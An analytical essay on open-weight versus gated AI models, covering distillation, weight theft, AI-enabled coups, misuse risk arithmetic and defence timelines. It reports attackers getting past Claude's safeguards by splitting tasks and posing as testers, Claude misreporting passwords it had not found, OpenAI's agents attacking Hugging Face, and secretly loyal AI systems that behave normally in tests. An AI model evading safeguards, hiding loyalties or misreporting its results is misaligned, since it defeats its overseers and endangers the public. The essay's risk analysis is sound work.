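Distillation may explain part of the short lag. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which passes on much of the stronger model's behaviour without access to its weights. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies have made large gains this way, though several of them deny it. The method is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the answers contain only what the stronger model can already do.

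American companies are making their models harder to imitate. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers now obscure their models' reasoning because it is especially useful to imitators. The US government has also tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips in Asian data centres. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as a result. Raschka's figures do not yet show this growth. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor was only 64 days behind.

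British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyber attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. A model that refuses dangerous requests produces few dangerous answers for an imitator to learn from. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help the testers develop attacks. The American testers, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed models.

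Theft of the weights would cut the lag to almost nothing. The research organisation RAND has a widely used scale of five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and level 5 should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, citing a *Financial Times* report from early December, puts both companies at or just below level 3. That rating rests on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, but it fits what the companies are doing. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they are recruiting former intelligence staff, and Anthropic gave protecting its weights as one of its reasons for its winter delay.

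Anyone who stole a frontier model would still need chips to run it. States have them, while a criminal group would have to rent them without attracting attention. So a stolen model would probably reach a rival government long before it reached the public.

### Why the same lag matters more when progress speeds up

The importance of open models' four-month lag depends on how much progress AI makes in that time. If AI progressed ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, open models would be behind by as much progress as now takes 40 months. Epoch AI estimates that the present lag equals 8 points on its index. At ten times the pace, it would equal 80 points, which is five times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. To stay as close as they are today, open developers would have to cut the lag to about 12 days.

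Defenders would also struggle to keep up. AISI treats the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Hospitals and power companies cannot test and install repairs ten times faster just because AI research has sped up. They would have the same four months to prepare for 40 months' worth of new attack methods. Giving them the frontier model early would help, which is one of the main arguments for gated access.

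### Who gets past the gate

In 2026, the three leading American companies restricted access in different ways. OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the *Free Press Journal*. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to admit more users through a programme called Daybreak.

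Anthropic lets anyone with an account use Claude Fable but limits Claude Mythos to users it has approved. In its June report on the two models, the company says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, but it had released all four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, so the restriction seems mostly to have delayed access.

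Companies whose software millions of people use have the strongest claim to early access, because one repair to that software protects all its users. Developers also have reason to prefer organisations they already know and can easily check. A small firm, a local hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program can need the model just as much but is much less likely to get it.

These outsiders benefit from other people's repairs only after installing them, and attackers can exploit the delay. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes showed where the flaws were. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

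Countries differ in the same way. In early December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are moving their own systems to safer methods by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. Publishing the details at once could have helped attackers everywhere, so the secrecy was probably right. But a country without a frontier company depends on others to decide when it hears about such a danger, so it may start protecting itself later than countries that were told first.

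### The case for many holders

OpenAI began with the opposite policy. In the 2015 interview that Scott Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?*, Elon Musk said the founders wanted AI to be widespread, and Sam Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When asked about a "Dr. Evil", Altman gave an argument with three premises.

One argument for wide access is that most people are good, so most AI systems would be in good hands. Few would dispute this, but well-meaning users protect others from a malicious one only if their systems can stop what his system does.

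Altman's argument therefore also depends on defence working about as well as attack when both sides have similar tools. This is sometimes true in computer security. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Biology may be much worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

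His remaining premise is that a single dominant AI would be worse than many, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands. This premise doesn't depend on defenders acting quickly or on biology favoring them. But it supports having several holders who can check one another, which is far fewer than everyone.

People who defend open weights in 2026 also make a more practical case. Users who have the weights can keep private data on their own machines, adapt the model and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including work by AISI, is impossible without the weights. Open models can also meet needs that large companies have had little reason to serve. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a longtime campaigner against control of the web by one company, points to a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language.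 The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

The cassava model, however, is small and harmless. Examples like it show that a ban on all open models would do real damage, but they are little help in deciding whether a company should publish the weights of a system like Mythos. The permanence of a release matters most in that decision, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to help criminals but cannot recall published weights.

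OpenAI has moved far from Altman's promise. Pilz and colleagues note that it published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but included almost none in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It also withholds Astra's full cyber abilities from nearly all its customers.

### The case for few holders

Alexander opened his reply to OpenAI's founders with a parable. Some elites in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and post the instructions to every household. Anyone can build it from car parts, but a mistake in building it destroys the hemisphere. Within a week both hemispheres are gone. AI resembles this bomb only if several things are true, and the evidence on them has changed since 2015.

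**AI moves quickly from weak to overwhelming.** Alexander argued from evolution that this could happen. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but their descendants took only tens of thousands of years to build nuclear weapons. If small changes to a brain can matter so much, an AI as clever as a cow might be only a few steps from one far cleverer than people. Such a jump would leave no time for many AI systems to balance one another. So far, progress has been fast but without a jump of this kind, and open models have stayed within months of the leaders. But no AI has yet built its successor without human help, and a jump seems most likely when one does.

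**Powerful AI is hard to control.** The attack on Hugging Face supports this premise. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards is unlikely to control it any better than OpenAI controlled its agents.

**If the designs are public, the least careful person sets the pace.** Alexander imagined a careless rival downloading a careful team's plans and running them. Today that rival would also need an enormous amount of computing power, and would be behind the leaders if it started from months-old weights. Open models affect the pace less directly. When a free model matches a company's older product, the company can charge well only for something newer, so it has a reason to keep releasing.

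Alexander argued from precedent that control by a few would be tolerable. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. He expected that a government would act if it noticed a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. Even a world run by Google's founder seemed to him far better than extinction. He assumed throughout that the threat would come from a company and that the government would resist it.

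Alexander conceded that openness makes sense if AI advances slowly and is easy to control, because the main question is then who controls it. If AI advanced quickly, he would have kept the designs secret even if it obeyed its owners, since "Dr. Evil" would then be a real danger. Evidence about how fast AI advances and how easy it is to control should therefore affect people's views on openness much more than a general preference for freedom or caution.

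Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between kinds of openness. He favours publishing safety techniques, because everyone is safer when rivals copy them, and a project's goals, because rivals who know each other's aims may have less to fear. He is much more worried about publishing source code and scientific results, and perhaps also about revealing capabilities, because these can make the race closer just when a lead would be most useful for safety.

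Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months. A developer that is eight months ahead can do the work and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead falls to four months, it can't. This argument against publishing assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety. Anthropic has promised something close to this, in a policy that makes its commitment to delay depend on having a significant lead, but another leader might spend the time on sales. Gan's model favors publication, because publishing every finding immediately leaves no lead to race for.

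Bostrom also thought that the near-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that whether openness is good on balance depends partly on whom one wants to benefit. Openness probably speeds up AI development, and as with the timing of a launch, speed matters more to people alive now than to future generations.

### How a few could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed challenge to the view that control by a few would be tolerable. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

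A coup has always needed many people to go along with it. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow and failed, partly because some troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If a plot needs 100 people to obey, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only 0.6 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 90 of them, it rises to 60 per cent. Real soldiers watch what others do, so their choices aren't independent, but the example shows how a plot can be likely to fail even when each person is unlikely to refuse.

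Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection. In the most open one, a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He could present each step as a way to save money or as a military necessity, and by the time he gave an illegal order, there might be nobody left to refuse it.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a system to behave normally in every test but serve them when they chose. If the army later bought robots that ran on this system, these insiders could use them to seize power without commanding any soldiers. Self-improving AI makes this danger worse because, when AI systems do most of the work on their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on, and fewer employees would be able to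 notice.

In the remaining scenario, a few insiders have sole access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use them to gather power gradually until a coup would succeed. Something like the first stage has already happened, without the bad intent. For some time before December, a few people at two companies and in one government knew of weaknesses in the world's cryptography that almost nobody else knew about. The companies reported the weaknesses, and everyone else's safety depended on that choice.

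Their proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that no one can direct the strongest systems alone. AI companies should train models to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, with a coup, and should enforce rules on how their staff use them. Outside experts should check models for secret loyalties. Companies should share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no faction has them to itself. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

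A government that buys AI from several suppliers is harder to capture through a secret loyalty in one supplier's model. But it can also turn to another supplier when one refuses it, as the Pentagon did within hours of its break with Anthropic. Using several suppliers therefore protects against a corrupt company better than against a corrupt government, unless the law requires all suppliers to refuse the same things.

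These safeguards don't require open weights. Courts, legislatures, auditors and rival agencies could use a powerful model on its developer's machines without the public having it, and each could check the others. Every extra organisation with a copy of the weights would give thieves another target, whereas supervised access adds much less risk. Supervised access addresses much of the worry about a single dominant AI while keeping the model from malicious actors. It does little for small firms or poor countries, which would be left out unless someone granted them access.

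The coup scenarios assume AI much more capable than today's. No existing system can replace an army or a civil service, and a plan that depends on robots needs factories to build them, which takes time and attracts notice. But if a state waits to write rules until AI can replace its soldiers, the people who could abuse the technology will already be powerful.

### Whether a lead of a few months can last

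A small group can do much more with a lead in AI if nobody can catch up. In ordinary conditions, a lead is stable but modest. If two developers follow the same path four months apart, and their systems' capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's system is always about 1.3 times as capable as the follower's.

Self-improvement could turn a fixed lag into a growing advantage. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower still reaches every point four months after the leader. But when the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.3 times as capable as the follower. It is 1.6 times as capable after the second, 2.2 times after the third and six times after the fifth, which comes before the end of the second year.

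Such acceleration cannot continue for long, since it would imply infinite capability after 24 months. Ideas may become harder to find, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, or the leader may run out of chips or electricity. When progress slows, the follower reaches the same limits four months later and the gap closes again, much as Pilz and colleagues describe for a performance ceiling.

Pilz and colleagues say that improvements in algorithms now spread mainly through employees who change companies, and other developers often find the same idea independently. Theft could give a rival the whole system. The leader can slow this spread by no longer selling its best model, so that nobody can distil it, and its government can restrict chips. But the leader would then lose income it needs for computing power, at least until its AI can earn money another way.

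The record up to the end of 2026 favours the view that leads are temporary. General lags between public models have stayed at a few months, even as companies handed over more of their research to AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it would not show a growing lead among models that companies keep private.

Alexander offered the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a hopeful precedent. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States mostly did not press its advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. But it had few bombs, and using them to rule the world would have meant another great war just after the last one. A holder of advanced AI might be able to act more quietly and with less effort, for instance by sabotaging a rival's data centres. But nuclear deterrents might still protect its rivals, as James Fearon expects.

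A temporary lead can have permanent effects. A group that used a four-month lead to take control of a government could then decide who was allowed to build AI. Rivals who matched its model in the fifth month might no longer be free to use theirs.

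## Misuse as the number of users grows

Taking over a government requires a lead over everyone else, but doing great damage may not. Someone who only wants to destroy can use a model that thousands of other people also have. The amount of misuse to expect therefore depends on how many people can use a dangerous capability, how many of them would use it to do harm, and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

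Suppose each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, through misuse or carelessness, and that nothing one actor does affects the others. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe each year is 1 per cent with ten actors, 9.5 per cent with a hundred and 63 per cent with a thousand. To keep the risk from a million users at 1 per cent a year, the average *p* would have to be about one in 100 million.

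### What the formula leaves out

Actors are not really independent, because they face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an easy way of causing a catastrophe exists. If it does, each of a thousand actors has a 1 per cent chance of using it this year, and if it doesn't, none of them can cause a catastrophe. The average *p* is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 per cent instead of 63. When actors' risks rise and fall together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe. It also doesn't show how many might come at once. If the easy method exists, ten actors on average would use it in the first year.

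Imitation, by contrast, raises the risk of misuse, so a formula that ignores it gives too low a figure. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Even a failed attack might inspire others, and an attacker who posts a working method online raises *p* for everyone who reads it.

The formula also uses the same *p* for everyone, which can make little difference if *p* is the correct average. If ten people in a million each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none, the total risk is 40 per cent, and the formula gives 39 per cent. But the average is hard to estimate from the few actors who have access today. They are mostly companies with security staff and lawyers, so their record is no guide to the rare person who wants destruction for its own sake. Companies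 that train frontier models also risk losing control of them, which ordinary subscribers don't, so applying a company's *p* to millions of subscribers could greatly exaggerate the danger.

Finally, *p* rises as models improve and falls as defences improve. If a thousand actors start with a *p* of 0.1 per cent and it halves every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 86 per cent, and most of that risk comes in the first two years. If the number of actors doubles each year while *p* halves, the risk stays at 63 per cent a year. Better defences reduce the total risk only if they improve faster than access spreads.

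### When the most optimistic person decides

More users can lead to more harm even when all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies people who all want the common good but must guess whether some action would serve it. Any of them can take the action alone, so the one with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. For the same reason, the winner of an auction is likely to overpay. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

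In the paper's model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead only if its error is above 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Five actors all judge correctly with probability 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so at least one goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. With twenty actors, this rises to 97 per cent. If twenty developers could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, it would probably become public even if all of them were conscientious and usually right.

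Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the bias. People can do this in several ways. The table applies Bostrom and colleagues' model to five actors. It includes a beneficial action, with a true value of +1, because a rule that prevented every action would be useless.

| How five actors decide | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial action (+1) goes ahead |
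|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They share their estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse. When any one actor can block an action, the most pessimistic actor decides the outcome, which is a problem for treaties that everyone has to ratify.

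Sharing estimates works best in the model, but actors may not know who else is in their position, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous. A scientist who has found a way to make a virus deadlier cannot safely ask everyone what to do with it. Actors who cannot share their estimates can still set a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if there are four actors, and the values of actions vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, each actor should act only on an estimate above 1. The chance that somebody takes the harmful action then falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the beneficial one still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. Each actor could also imagine a vote and act only if the majority would approve.

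Real votes and agreements have worked in science. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. But deciding who should vote is hard. If only those able to act can vote, the public and any developer that refused to build a dangerous model have no say in whether others publish one.

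The most awkward evidence against the principle comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" whether their principle would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against them. In the principle's defense, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was partly corrected. The historical record also cannot include a unilateral act that wiped out humanity, so it is a better guide to leaks and inventions than to irreversible actions.

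*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower objection that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting all agents. Actors who know about it can correct for it, as the four cautious ones do above. But a company in a race has a reason not to, because it may lose to a rival that trusts its own first estimate.

The curse also weakens if developers all make the same mistakes. Five developers that relied on one flawed safety test would behave like a single developer and take the harmful action 16 per cent of the time, but none of them would be able to notice the error.

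### If destruction became easy

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. It was luck that a bomb actually takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to produce.

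Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless three conditions change. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The three conditions are that states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, that nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual".

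The danger depends on how easy an attack is relative to the damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Some groups have been willing to try, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995 and sought both nuclear and biological weapons.

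Reducing the number of such people would help little. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Halving the group to 500 then saves civilisation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of about 10 per cent. With a million people and the same kind of uncertainty, halving the group helps in only 5 per cent of cases. Bostrom gives the same range of 5 to 10 per cent.

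In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers stopping people before they act. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system might have to exist before anyone discovers a dangerous technology, because a blogger could spread a simple method within hours, while building the system would take years. A government could build it and leave it mostly switched off.

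Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't recommend the Panopticon on balance. He says it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow alternatives. Given the coup scenarios in the previous section, this looks like the central objection, because a group that controlled such a system would have the means to stay in power.

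The system would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. If it missed one plotter in a thousand, eight would get through, and one plotter with the worst technologies is enough to cause a catastrophe.

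The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in the technology world think small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. His point about data is a good reason not to build a Panopticon now, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a black ball might not show up in any trend before somebody used it.

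### Evidence from biology

Leading language models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But these tests don't measure whether a beginner can get useful answers from a model and then carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial on this question. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't choose measures to suit the results.

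Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone, and gave them laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis, AI appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

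This result counts against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn an ordinary person into a capable bioweapon maker. Hands-on skill seems to have been a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect, and it didn't test trained biologists, who already have the skill and might gain more from expert advice. The models were also well behind those of late 2026. The result is compatible with Anthropic's judgement in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, because that judgement concerns a stronger model and more capable users.

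### Evidence from computer attacks

Computer attacks don't require laboratory skill, and AI has already done much of the work in a real campaign. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be testing a client's security.

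Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so its percentages are hard for outsiders to verify. The campaign is better evidence that AI lets skilled groups attack more targets at once than that it lets beginners do what once required an expert. Anthropic detected the operation and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model.

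AI models' cyber skills have grown quickly in controlled tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Since then, as the last section described, downloadable models have come within months of the best closed ones on such tests, and one has used published fixes for Firefox to build working attacks. Test networks often have no defender who notices and blocks intruders, so these results probably overstate how well the models would do against well-run organisations, though many hospitals and small firms have nobody monitoring their networks either.

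### Whether attack or defence gains more

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that when both sides invest more, the attacker often gains at first and the defender later.

Their model of software is simple enough to work through. A system contains *N* hidden flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

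*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9. The next table shows what happens as better tools help both sides equally. The model doesn't account for users who never install updates, so the last column shows the results if a fifth of the flaws the defender finds stay unrepaired for that reason.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if a fifth stay unrepaired |
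|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, which benefits the attacker. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, so little remains to exploit. If AI becomes good enough to find almost all flaws faster than programmers create new ones, defenders will have the advantage in the long run. But the period before then may be dangerous, and the last column shows that finding flaws is not enough if hospitals and power companies don't install the repairs.

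Garfinkel and Dafoe add that highly optimised tools may lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can then repair them.

More attackers make the defender's task harder. If ten attackers each find 10 of the 100 flaws and share their results, they will together find about 65. A defender who has repaired 10 would then face about 59 usable flaws, compared with 9 if there were only one attacker. Ten defenders who share their discoveries would reduce the 59 to about 23. Defenders can also share more freely than criminals, who risk exposing a flaw when they share it.

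Defence eventually wins in this kind of contest if four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack makes an attack there fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since a ship cannot completely surround itself with interceptors. For such attacks, more investment on both sides may keep helping the attacker.

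Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why biology is worrying. A vaccine against one germ does nothing against a different one, and a designer may have a vast number to choose from. Even a good vaccine takes time to make and give to people, so the first condition may fail as well. Masks, clean air and drugs that work against whole families of viruses each protect against many pathogens at once, so they may be the closest thing biology has to a repair that works against every attack.

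Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is less worried about new technology in general. The argument rests partly on a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of better weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that this stability is interesting but objects that deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence. For example, a city has almost no defence against nuclear weapons, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945, largely because the states that own them fear retaliation. Retaliation does not deter someone who is willing to die, and such people are the main worry when access becomes wide.

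### How long defenders have

If AI helps attackers first and defenders later, much depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers cannot yet do it.

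Toner was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks this can work for a while but not indefinitely. Inspectors can watch the few computing centres able to train the best model, but the falling costs described earlier eventually make any fixed capability achievable on a home computer. She compares this to a world in which a bomb took less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary field were enough. Inspectors in that world would have to watch every landowner and would still fail.

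Toner would use the buffer to prepare. She suggests that governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks sooner and help operators of power and water systems rebuild their security. She stresses that these are sketches and that she is not an expert in either field. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also favours resilience, because it spreads defences across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint, as restricting access does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a crucial complement to restrictions. That framing seems better, because a restriction that eventually fails may still give society time to adapt.

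Suppose experts can see a dangerous capability coming six months before the first model has it, and it then takes eight months to reach open models, as in the earlier example. Hospitals would have 14 months to prepare. If they need 18, they are exposed for four months. With a thousand potential attackers who each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe in those four months is 28 per cent. Delaying the spread by four months or seeing the danger four months earlier would give hospitals enough time. Toner recommends both.

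Early warnings can be wrong. Toner thought that the buffer for models able to help beginners create known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of this. The trial with novices suggests that the capability was further off, at least in practice. A premature warning uses up some money and credibility, but most of the precautions it prompts, such as stockpiling masks, also help against natural outbreaks.

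### What self-improvement does to the buffer

Self-improving AI could shorten both the warning period and the preparation time, but probably not equally. AI can write software repairs and design vaccines faster, but it can do much less to speed up clinical trials, factory construction or the replacement of old hospital equipment. If progress becomes ten times faster but AI can accelerate only 12 of the 18 months of preparation, preparation would still take about seven months.

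| | Buffer | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 6 + 8 = 14 months | 12 + 6 = 18 months | Exposed for 4 months |
| Ten times faster, and access spreads ten times faster | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 months | 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 months | Exposed for 5.8 months |
| Ten times faster, but access takes as long to spread | 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 months | 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 months | Ready with 1.4 months to spare |

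In this example, faster progress helps defenders unless access also spreads faster, in which case it hurts them. AI can speed up that spread by helping open developers catch up, but a leader may also slow it by no longer selling its best model.

The last row covers only one threat. Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the possibility of losing control of AI. If the same hospital staff had to handle two threats in turn, the slow part of the work would take 12 months instead of six, and the second defence would be ready only after 13.2 months. The hospitals would be exposed again, even though access had not spread any faster.

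She also points out that a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Self-improving AI would be likely to discover such techniques, because part of its research is finding ways to get more out of existing models. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could use the technique as soon as it became public, so there would be no buffer for that capability.

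## Rules that would change the incentives

A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken by a rival, so most proposals try to bind all the leading companies at once. Some rules forbid the fastest choices. Others try to make companies and states want to go more slowly by changing how many actors are racing, how much they gain by finishing first, how bad each thinks a rival's success would be, how much rivals can see of each other's work, or who has access to the results. The rules now in force mostly affect what outsiders can see. Two proposals of 30 November 2026, one from Anthropic's chief executive and one from OpenAI's leaders, would also limit speed.

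### A waiting period in law

Amodei used the essay that announced Anthropic's winter delay to outline a US law. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe its five parts:

- **Risk assessment:** a developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
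- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed private testers would examine each frontier model and check how well the company guards it against theft. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent evaluators with access like an employee's would check that safeguards work as the company claims.
- **Waiting period:** a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
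- **Pacing:** an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety standards a company must meet before crossing them.

Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers thresholds because they reward a company for improving safety. A fixed cap would also restrict companies less as algorithms improved.

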